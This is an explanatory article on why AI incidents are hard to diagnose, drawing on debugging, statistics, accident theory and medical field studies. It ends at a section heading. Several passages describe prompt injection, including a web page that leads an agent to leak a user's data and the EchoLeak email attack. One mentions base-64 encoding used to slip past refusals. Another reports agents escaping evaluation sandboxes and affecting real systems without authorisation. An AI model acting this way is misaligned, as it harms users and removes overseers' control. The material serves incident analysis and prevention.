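# Why AI incidents are hard to diagnose

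## What it means to diagnose an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm. For example, a driverless car may hit a pedestrian, or a customer may act on false advice from a chatbot. Diagnosing an incident means establishing why it happened, well enough to prevent similar incidents.

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and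 intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. The OECD's short explainer *Name it to tame it* distinguishes the two by whether harm has actually occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes near misses, while *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that recent laws define narrower categories.

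The definition does not require that the AI system malfunctioned. Perset and colleagues list several ways in which a system can be linked to an incident, and in some of them it works as intended. For example, a car changes lanes to avoid a collision, and a driver who has not seen the danger steers it back. Early accounts often get the link wrong. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) cites a headline that said an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

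### Failure, fault and cause

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out the standard engineering vocabulary for breakdowns as three linked terms. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error", and it can lie dormant until something activates it. On this definition, people infer faults, so diagnosis involves judgement.

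A contributing factor is a condition that made the incident more likely or more severe. Most incidents have several. The root cause is the contributing factor that investigators stop at and propose to correct. *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) treats "fault" and "root cause" as the same thing. This works better for a crashed server than for an event involving people, and safety researchers dispute whether events involving people have root causes at all.

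"Correct service" also requires some statement of what is correct. Avižienis and colleagues recognize that a system can meet its specification and still fail because the specification was inadequate. Much of the specification for a chatbot that is supposed to be helpful is unwritten, so people may disagree about whether it failed before they ask why.

### The parts of a system and when they change

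A modern AI system is built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them based on data. A language model produces text, and an agent is typically a language model connected to other software so that it can take actions such as browsing the web, running code or sending email.

A fault can lie in the model or in anything around it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, and Yu and colleagues together catalogue faults in most parts of the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, also include the people and routines around it.

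| Part | What it is | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | False, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned examples |
| Feedback data | Ratings of the model's answers, by people or other models | Raters prefer agreeable answers to correct ones |
| Learning method | The procedure that turns data and feedback into weights | Further training on a narrow task erases earlier knowledge |
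| Weights | The values that training leaves behind | A targeted edit lowers performance on several benchmarks |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a developer or deployer places before every conversation | The instructions leave the system's role unclear |
| Scaffolding | The code around a model that builds its inputs, runs its tools and passes on its outputs | The agent receives only some of the error messages |
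| Tools | Browsers, programming environments, accounts | A usage limit blocks access to a customer's order history |
| Retrieved information | Documents, web pages and emails that the system fetches | A page is out of date or carries hidden instructions |
| Serving software and hardware | What runs the model and delivers its answers | A wrong file path stops the model from loading |
| Users and institution | The people who instruct, check and rely on the system | Staff have no clear route for raising a problem |

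An AI incident does not always have a single faulty component. Pan and colleagues imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and a technician accepts it and makes the wrong repair, yet no component appears to have failed when considered alone.

Different people change these parts at different times. A developer first trains the model on a large body of data and then refines it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent improvements to this later work, known as post-training. Next a deployer, often another company, adds a system prompt, scaffolding and tools. Once the system is in use, the model's weights may stay fixed for months while its surroundings change. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, and it is called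 drift when the difference grows over time. Yu and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between an input and the right answer. For a fraud detector, the inputs change when customers adopt new payment methods, and the relation changes when a pattern that used to signal fraud becomes normal behaviour.

Avižienis and colleagues count every modification during use as maintenance, and maintenance as a form of development. Anything that can go wrong when building a system can therefore also go wrong when updating or repairing it. Retraining, a data update, a new system prompt or a repair may each change a system's behaviour. Pan and colleagues conclude that the affected parts need new tests after a change to a prompt, model or tool, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

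### Four steps of debugging, and what a learned model lacks

If a shop's billing program charges some customers twice, a programmer would reproduce the failure, find the code that causes it, change one thing, and check that the change fixed the problem.

To reproduce the failure, she feeds the same order to the same version of the program and watches the double charge appear again. Some ordinary bugs can't be reproduced this way, usually because they depend on timing, but most can. A language model normally chooses each piece of text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. To repeat a run exactly, investigators need the model version, the settings, the random seed and the complete input. The input is often the hardest to recover. For an agent, it includes every web page and tool result along the way, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting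 security incidents with agents, warns that manipulated material may be present only briefly and gone after the incident. Providers also change a model's weights and how requests are routed without notice. For that reason, *NovaFabric* (2026) describes rerunning an agent as a new experiment, not a reproduction. This point is sound, although the document presents a recording tool and its makers have an interest in making it.

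A failure that occurs at random can take many runs to reproduce. If it occurs in a fraction *p* of independent runs, an investigator needs about 3/*p* runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, that is about 3,000 runs.

The next step is to localise the fault. The programmer follows the billing program line by line until she finds where a value first goes wrong. She can do this because, according to Yu and colleagues, developers of conventional systems write the decision logic into the source code, whereas a neural network derives its logic from data. Her method still works for the software around the model. An investigator can learn from logs that the scaffolding cut off a message or that a server loaded the wrong file, and many failures are of this kind. Yu and colleagues count 173 outages of ChatGPT in 2023, and engineers developed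 these methods for failures like outages. The method fails inside the model, because an investigator with full access can print every weight and still not find one that contains the rule behind the output.

At the third step, the programmer edits one line and leaves everything else alone. If the double charge disappears, she has good evidence that the line was at fault. Most of the causal knowledge in debugging comes from this step, but it is hard to carry out on a learned model because further training changes a great many weights together. To find out whether a particular batch of training data produced a behaviour, investigators would have to retrain the model without that batch, which is rarely affordable for a large model. They can separately vary parts of the model's setting, such as the system prompt, a retrieved page or a tool. Such tests often provide the best evidence available,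 though they reveal more about what triggers a behaviour than about why the weights respond to the trigger as they do.

Finally, the programmer runs the failing order again, and then all the older tests, to catch regressions, which are cases that the program handled correctly before the change but fails after it. For a language model, success on the original request is weak evidence that the model will handle the same request in other words. Ezell and colleagues cite work in which some systems complied with malicious requests that they would normally refuse when someone encoded the requests in base-64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. Because chance also affects the results, three thousand runs without a failure show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, and only for inputs like the ones in the test.

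### A framework for incidents with agents

If the debugger's routine does not fully apply to AI incidents, investigators need another way to decide what to look for. Ezell and colleagues, at Harvard University and the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose one for incidents involving AI agents. They draw on "human factors" methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes, and they sort those causes into three categories.

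System factors stay the same from one use to the next and include the agent's training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding. Contextual factors are specific to each use: how the user defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Cognitive errors are the flaws that lead most directly to the harm, and the framework divides them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must add payments to a website. It might overlook part of the existing code (observation), miss that subscriptions require repeated billing (understanding), build its own form for card numbers when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action).

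Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable flaws in behaviour and make no claim about a human-like mind. Saying that an agent "misunderstood" a request is therefore closer to describing the failure than explaining it. The description is still useful because it helps investigators group similar failures and decide what to test.

Each category calls for different records. Investigators can use documentation, change logs and scaffolding logs to examine system factors, and user prompts, outside material and details of the tools to examine contextual ones. For cognitive errors, they have less to work with, mainly the model's answers, actions and chain of thought (the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer or action). They can also check timestamps and settings or run the model again. Cognitive errors are the category nearest to the harm, but the evidence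 for them is the hardest to interpret because, as the paper acknowledges, the written reasoning does not always match the process that led to the output.

Many of these records are also short-lived. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some approved customers.

The framework is a source of hypotheses, and its makers do not claim that it covers every cause. Its three categories have no separate place for organisational influences or supervision, which are two of the four levels in the aviation scheme they cite. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, gives organisational decisions as much weight as the technical analysis. It cites the example of aviation investigators, who almost always find factors such as maintenance schedules and training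 behind the immediate failure. Sidhu and colleagues likewise want operators to preserve records of oversight, approval and escalation.

### One event, several correct descriptions

The paper's main example is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in material an agent will process so that the model treats it as an instruction. In the example, an agent visits a web page for its user, the page contains a prompt injection, and the agent sends the user's private information to a stranger.

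The system-factor description of this incident is that the scaffolding failed to filter its inputs, and the repair is a better filter. The contextual description is that the agent had access to a page with malicious text, and the operator could block such pages or limit what the agent can reach. The cognitive description is that the agent failed to put the user's request above a stranger's command, which suggests training the model to rank instructions by their source.

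All three descriptions can be true at once. Removing any one of the conditions would make the leak less likely, so each is a contributing factor. Which one investigators call the root cause depends on where they stop looking, and that may well depend on who they are, because the developer, the deployer and the user can each fix different things.

Some descriptions of an incident are incompatible with each other. In 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed an email with hidden instructions to make it release confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the safeguards had let the email through, but not whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied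 anyway. The two explanations call for different repairs. To choose between them, investigators would need the logs, the reasoning text and the documentation of Copilot's defences, none of which was public.

Good records are enough to diagnose many AI incidents, as with any other software. When they are not enough, three difficulties are common. First, failures depend on the combination of model, data and setting, so investigators who examine only one part may find nothing wrong with it. Second, retraining, data updates and repairs after an incident change the system, sometimes before anyone has begun to study it. Third, a system's outputs, including its stated reasoning, often fit more than one cause.

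## Theoretical reasons why behaviour does not identify its cause

When investigators cannot choose between explanations of an incident, it is often because logs are missing. But four arguments, from software engineering, statistics and the study of industrial accidents, suggest that even a complete record of the system's behaviour would not fully solve the problem. None of them shows that investigators can never find a cause, and some stand up to criticism much better than others.

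### Entangled parts

Engineers divide ordinary software into parts with narrow connections, so that they can change one part and predict which others the change will affect. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) draws on the authors' experience at Google to argue that learned models undermine this practice. It calls the problem entanglement and summarises it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input shift, or if engineers add or remove an input, the model may use all its other inputs differently after retraining. Changing the training settings or the selection of data may have the same effect.

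This happens because training chooses all the weights together to make one total error small, so the best value for each weight depends on the others. The simplest case is a model that predicts a number *y* by multiplying two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and adding the results. If all the quantities are measured from their averages, the value of *w*₁ that gives the smallest average squared error for a given *w*₂ is

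*w*₁ = (cov(*x*₁, *y*) − *w*₂ · cov(*x*₁, *x*₂)) / var(*x*₁)

where "var" is how much a quantity varies and "cov" is how far two quantities vary together. Because *w*₂ appears in the formula for *w*₁, neither weight has a correct value of its own unless the two inputs are uncorrelated. A large language model has billions of weights, and the words it takes as input are strongly related to each other.

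A correct repair can therefore cause a failure. Suppose a model has learned to estimate shipping costs from the readings of a warehouse scale that reads 5% heavy. The model will have learned to compensate for the error, so when someone recalibrates the scale, the estimates will be about 5% too low. An investigator will then find that the scale is accurate and the model's weights haven't changed. Sculley and colleagues warn of silent corrections like this one. They also point out that when a system combines the predictions of several models, improving one model can make the system less accurate if that model's remaining errors are more like those of the others. Other teams sometimes use a model's output without telling its owners, so improving the model can cause a failure in another system whose operators changed nothing.

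Sculley and colleagues report experience and give no measurements. Their slogan also overstates their argument, which is that other weights *may* change. The argument is mostly about retraining. While the weights stay fixed, an investigator can vary one input at a time, and the paper recommends removing each input in turn to see whether the model needs it. Entanglement therefore makes it hard to say which part of a model is at fault, or to apply a diagnosis to the next version, but an investigator can still measure how a particular change affected the whole system.

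### Causes that work together

Such measurements may still not show how much each change contributed, which is often what people want to know after an incident. Suppose the operator of an assistant installs a model update and a new system prompt, and the assistant fails on the following shares of requests:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| Updated model | 2% | 20% |

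If the update and the prompt change go live on the same day, the operator's records show only that the failure rate rose from 1% to 20%. Either change alone might have caused the rise, or it might have required both. Engineers can find out by testing each change without the other.

Now suppose they have done so and have the full table. Removing the update would lower the failure rate from 20% to 2%, a saving of 18 percentage points. Removing the new prompt would also save 18 points. The two savings add up to 36 points, although the total rise was only 19. If the engineers instead add each change to the original system, each accounts for 1 point, and the remaining 17 points belong to the combination. (Even that figure depends on a convention. Each change alone doubles the failure rate, so someone who expects effects to multiply would predict 4% for the pair, not 3%, and would find an interaction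 of 16 points.)

The same difficulty affects individual failures. In every 100 requests, 20 fail with both changes in place, 2 would fail with the new prompt alone, and 2 would fail with the model update alone. So at least 18 of the 20 failures would not have happened without the update, and at least 18 would not have happened without the new prompt. The team that wrote the prompt and the team that updated the model can each show that at least nine-tenths of the failures depended on the other team's change.

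In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among the factors that produced it. His rule averages what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be added. The update adds 1 point if it comes first and 18 if it comes second, so its share is 9.5 points. The prompt's share is also 9.5, for a total of 19. His is the only rule that satisfies a particular short list of fairness conditions, including that factors with equal effects get equal shares.

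But the shares are a convention, and nothing in the system corresponds to 9.5 points. If the prompt came second, an investigator who followed the order of events would assign 1 point to the update and 18 to the prompt. Shapley shares also depend on how investigators count the factors. Suppose the new prompt consists of two edits that have an effect only together. Counting the edits separately reduces the update's share from 9.5 points to about 6.7, although every failure rate in the table stays the same. Some feature-attribution methods use Shapley's rule to divide a model's output among its inputs, and an impossibility theorem limits what investigators can infer from the resulting scores.

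Interactions between parts also increase the amount of testing needed. A system with ten parts, each in an old or a new version, has 1,024 possible combinations, and each needs many runs if failures are rare. Investigators will normally test only the few combinations they suspect, and they can't safely estimate how often the others fail from the failure rates of single parts. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If two agents each fail on 1% of tasks, both would fail on about one task in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but could fail together on as many as one in 100 if the failures had a shared cause.

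### Models that score alike

Investigators can also be unsure how a single model reaches its answers, even when nothing around it changes. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it could produce many models that score about equally well on fresh data from the same source as the training data. Which of these models it produces depends on arbitrary details, such as the random values training starts from.

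D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average number of days *D* for which a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/*D*, so early case counts determine only this difference. For instance, a β of 0.5 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so does a β of 0.35 with 20 infectious days. These two versions of the model fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak and the second about 58%. In the pair of forecasts that D'Amour and colleagues plot, the peaks are orders of magnitude apart. More early case counts would not help to choose between the versions, but a medical study of how long patients stay infectious would.

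The team then looked for the same problem in large neural networks. In one test, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network for recognising objects in photographs, on a large image collection called ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed used in training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a measure of the spread between copies) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

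Most of the fall, about 56 points, was common to all the copies, so an investigator who blamed the pixelation would be right. Underspecification explains only why some copies did worse than others. How much the copies differed also depended on the test. When the images were too bright, the standard deviation was just 0.3 points. A larger network with much more training data did far better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5% with a standard deviation of 0.8, but its copies differed more when the researchers changed the contrast.

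An experiment with language models is closer to the problem of diagnosis because it concerns the reasons for an answer. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to score how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these results and the actual share of women in each profession was only 0.3 in some versions but 0.7 in others. The versions thus relied on gender to very different degrees, and their ordinary test scores gave almost no sign of it.

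In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described how many different models can fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. All the models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best are now usually called a "Rashomon set". D'Amour and colleagues add evidence that repeating an ordinary training run with a different seed produces a different model from such a set. An incident adds one observation that rules out the models that would have behaved correctly, but it can easily leave many others that would have failed for different reasons.

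### Where an investigation stops

Even investigators who know every event that led up to an incident must choose where to stop tracing its causes. Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, argued that they use a pragmatic "stop-rule". Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, lists common reasons for stopping: the event is of a familiar type, it is the first one that somebody could correct, the information runs out, or going further would embarrass the organisation.

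Rasmussen observed that investigators typically stop tracing causes when they reach an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or a train driver. According to Leveson, he explained that it is hard to continue "through" a person. A neural network poses a similar obstacle, because the logs lead back only as far as the model's output.

Leveson illustrates the choice with the crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. A pilot asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and later typed "R" into the flight computer. This selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Nobody disputes these events, but Leveson gives seven explanations of how they are linked. The pilot did not verify the new course, and the crew skipped a cross-check. The chart and the computer used different identifiers for the same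 beacon, and the computer did not warn that it had selected a distant one. The airline's training was inadequate, the company that supplied the charts had not told airlines about the differences, and no international standard covered the problem. Leveson thinks investigators need all seven to prevent similar crashes.

Where an investigation stops can have serious consequences. In 1972 the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed onto the control cables. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and tried only to prevent handlers from forcing it. Almost two years later the same sequence of failures brought down a full DC-10 near Paris and killed 346 people.

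*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human gets blamed when an automated system fails. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was the main cause. But the control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Elish also applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, whose safety driver faced possible criminal charges. She doesn't deny that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, but she objects to treating their actions in isolation from the decisions of designers, managers and regulators.

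In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, Perrow attributes the Three Mile Island accident to four failures, each of which the operators could easily have handled if it had occurred alone. He argues that such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly coupled that failures spread before anyone can intervene. According to Perrow, failures of single components are far more common and are preventable, and he does not count Chernobyl, Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the accidents his theory describes. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that an AI incident has a complicated cause just because the system is complicated.

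Perrow also points out that if investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame A and B, but no one examines the plants that had both conditions and no accident. In a case Leveson mentions, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge after leaving port with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. A sister ship had earlier made the crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. A reviewer who blames an AI incident on an ambiguous system prompt should likewise check how many other deployments use equally ambiguous prompts without trouble.

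Leveson concludes from cases like the ferry that safety is a property of the whole system. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable each made sensible decisions with the information they had, but none of them could see how those decisions would combine. An investigator looking for the component that failed would miss this interaction.

Pan and colleagues apply a similar view to AI. They diagnose failures at four levels: the technical components, the agent's cycle of observing and acting, whether the agent stayed within its authority, and the surrounding network and governance. Their example is a group of recent cybersecurity evaluations in which agents escaped their test environments. An agent found a route out, kept going past the intended boundary and affected real systems without authorisation, while the people running the evaluation oversaw it poorly.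 Investigators who considered only the first level would recommend closing the route, while those who considered only the last would recommend better supervision of evaluations. The framework helps investigators avoid overlooking a level, but it does not show which level matters most.

The same disagreement followed an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, which killed 165 people, most of them young girls. A preliminary military investigation traced the strike to a database that had wrongly listed the school as a military site for at least a decade. Some commentators still focused on AI's role in targeting, and others on how the military verifies intelligence. Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues that faulty information and faulty systems are separate problems, and that the information was at fault here because a person using the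 same database would have reached the same conclusion.

This comparison is sensible because it changes the decision-maker and keeps the data fixed. But it is a thought experiment, and it does not settle how to classify the lack of a check on the data. Santoro also reports that the school had long been clearly separate from the neighbouring military compound, so a check against recent images might have caught the error. Santoro would presumably count the missing check as a failure of information, while someone who thinks a targeting system should include such a check would count it as a failure of the system.

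### What experiments can settle

One reply to these arguments is that controlled changes can separate causes that look identical in the logs. Two extra tests were enough to fill in the table of failure rates, and restoring the warehouse scale's old setting would show why the shipping estimates were wrong.

Experiments can also reveal what a model relies on, though the answer may apply only to that model. D'Amour and colleagues studied 15 models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records about equally well. They altered details such as the recorded time of day in the test data to measure how much the predictions depended on hospital routine rather than the patient's condition. This dependence varied between models. They conclude from a similar result with language models that a stress test's results apply to an individual trained model and not to the method that produced it.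 Investigators therefore need the exact weights in use at the time of the incident, because a retrained copy may rely on different things.

A second reply is that a useful diagnosis needs only a factor that someone can change. The operator in the example can cut the failure rate from 20% to 2% by restoring the old prompt, without deciding how to divide the blame. This seems largely right, and engineers often end outages this way. But removing the factor also has to prevent the harm in other circumstances. McDonnell Douglas's remedy after the Windsor incident dealt with baggage handlers forcing the door, but left in place a floor that would collapse if the door opened for any other reason. Restoring the old prompt similarly leaves the updated model in service, and the next new prompt may cause the same failure.

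After these replies, the interaction argument applies only to the question of how much each cause contributed to an incident. That question matters to courts, insurers and companies that have contracts with each other, but much less to anyone trying to prevent the next failure. Entanglement is still a good reason to distrust an old diagnosis once a model has been retrained. Because of underspecification, investigators cannot infer how a model works from its test scores, and experiments overcome this problem only for the model and the kinds of input they test.

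Neither reply refutes the argument about stopping points, because it concerns a choice and not a lack of evidence. Experiments in a flight simulator might show that several of Leveson's seven factors made the Cali crash more likely, but they would not show which one to call *the* cause. Some explanations are still better than others. A factor that is convenient to blame did not contribute to the failure if removing it makes the failure neither rarer nor less severe.

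## Field studies of the same model in different settings

Field studies test a model on the inputs it receives in use. Researchers keep the model unchanged and measure how well it performs in another hospital, clinic or data centre. Much of this evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals record what later happened to each patient, so researchers can check the predictions against the outcomes. Some of the evidence is several years old.

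### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, offers a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Epic built the first version from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

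The usual measure of such a model is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), by Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan, found 0.63. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) reports that the study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations.

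About 7 in every 100 of those hospitalisations involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 18 of every 100, but only about 2 of those 18 involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and staff would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. A higher alert threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUROC, which takes every threshold into account.

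In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh explained why his team found the tool less accurate than Epic had. Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and discarded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under Epic's own definition.

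*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis, which shows how much the timing matters. When the researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they used only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The model and the hospital stayed the same, so excluding scores from after patients met the criteria was enough to lower the figure by 25 percentage points, more than the gap between Epic's figure and the one from 2021. The researchers suspect that the model picks up signs that clinicians already suspect sepsis, such as the tests and drugs they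 order.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) scored the same predictions for 198,494 encounters at a Massachusetts health system under three standard definitions. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. The model was a local copy of Epic's second version. For the first version, Dutta and colleagues cite an outside test that identified sepsis from diagnosis codes and reached 0.83, the top of Epic's range. This fits Singh's explanation.

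The hospital also makes a difference. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a single study of the first version at nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs had the highest rates of sepsis, about 12%, but a higher rate did not always go with a lower AUROC. One hospital with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60, and another with a rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70.

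### Were the hospital's records to blame?

Santoro blames faulty information for the Epic model's failures, as in the analysis of the Minab strike. According to Santoro, the records at Michigan were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with laboratory values and vital signs entered late or in fields the model could not read. A clinician relying on the same records would have had the same problem.

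Singh's explanation includes nothing like this. The inconsistent coding he complains about was in the bills that Epic used to label its development data. That is a fault in how Epic built the model, and tidier records at Michigan would not have corrected it.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions of Epic's model side by side on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The second version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. If poor records had been the limit, a better model using the same records should have done little better.

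This comparison at Michigan took place about five years after the period the 2021 study covered, and the records may have improved in the meantime. Missing data also affect the newer version. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, and at Michigan this left 30% of sepsis cases without a reliable score before onset. Late laboratory results may therefore have contributed to the 2021 result, but the evidence for Singh's two causes is much stronger.

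### Shortcuts in X-ray images

If the first Epic model did rely on clinicians' suspicions, it had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. An order for antibiotics is a good sign of sepsis in a database of past cases, but it is useless for warning a doctor who has not yet suspected sepsis.

The best-known shortcuts come from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed signs of pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did, so a model could predict pneumonia fairly well by recognizing where an image came from, without looking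 at the lungs. Sorting the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.86.

A network trained on images from two hospitals reached 0.93 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana. A second network, trained to recognise the source of an image, was right more than 99.9% of the time. One clue it used was the small metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right.

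This shows only that a network could have used the hospital as a shortcut. Indiana also had different patients and equipment, either of which might have lowered the score. To test for the shortcut, Zech and colleagues selected training images so that the pneumonia rate was either equal at the two hospitals or ten times higher at one. With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. With unequal rates, it did better at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. The images came from the same hospitals in each case, so the difference in rates must have caused the gap. This is stronger evidence than comparing hospitals can give, and the team could get it only because they controlled the training data.

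DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found a similar problem in early models for COVID-19, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021). Developers had typically taken their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy images from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. One model's AUROC was nearly perfect on images from familiar sources but about 0.7 on images from elsewhere. The researchers used feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an image contributed to the output, and a second network that altered images to make them look more or less like COVID-19 to the model. Both methods showed that the model responded to text markers and the edges of the image as well as to the lungs, but not how much of the fall in performance was due to the markers and how much to real differences among the patients.

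As the work on underspecification predicts, a network that relies on the lungs in an image and one that relies on the markers may appear equally accurate until they are used at another hospital.

### A screening system in Thai clinics

A model that has learned the right features can also fail because of the setting in which it is used. Google developed a system to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. In earlier tests, the system had performed about as well as specialists. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) is a field study of nurses using it at 11 clinics in Thailand.

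In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low. Its designers had intended it to reject poor images to avoid unreliable results. But many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so their photographs were worse than the ones used in development. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic, a two-hour outage halved the number of patients that nurses could screen that day.

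An investigator with only the system's logs would have found many blurred or dark images and a model that handled them as its designers intended. Beede and colleagues learned why the images were poor by visiting the clinics and interviewing the staff. But observation doesn't show how many of the 393 refusals better lighting would have prevented. Cameras, training and the strictness of the quality check could also have contributed, and separating their effects would have required changing one factor at a time.

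### The same language model from different providers

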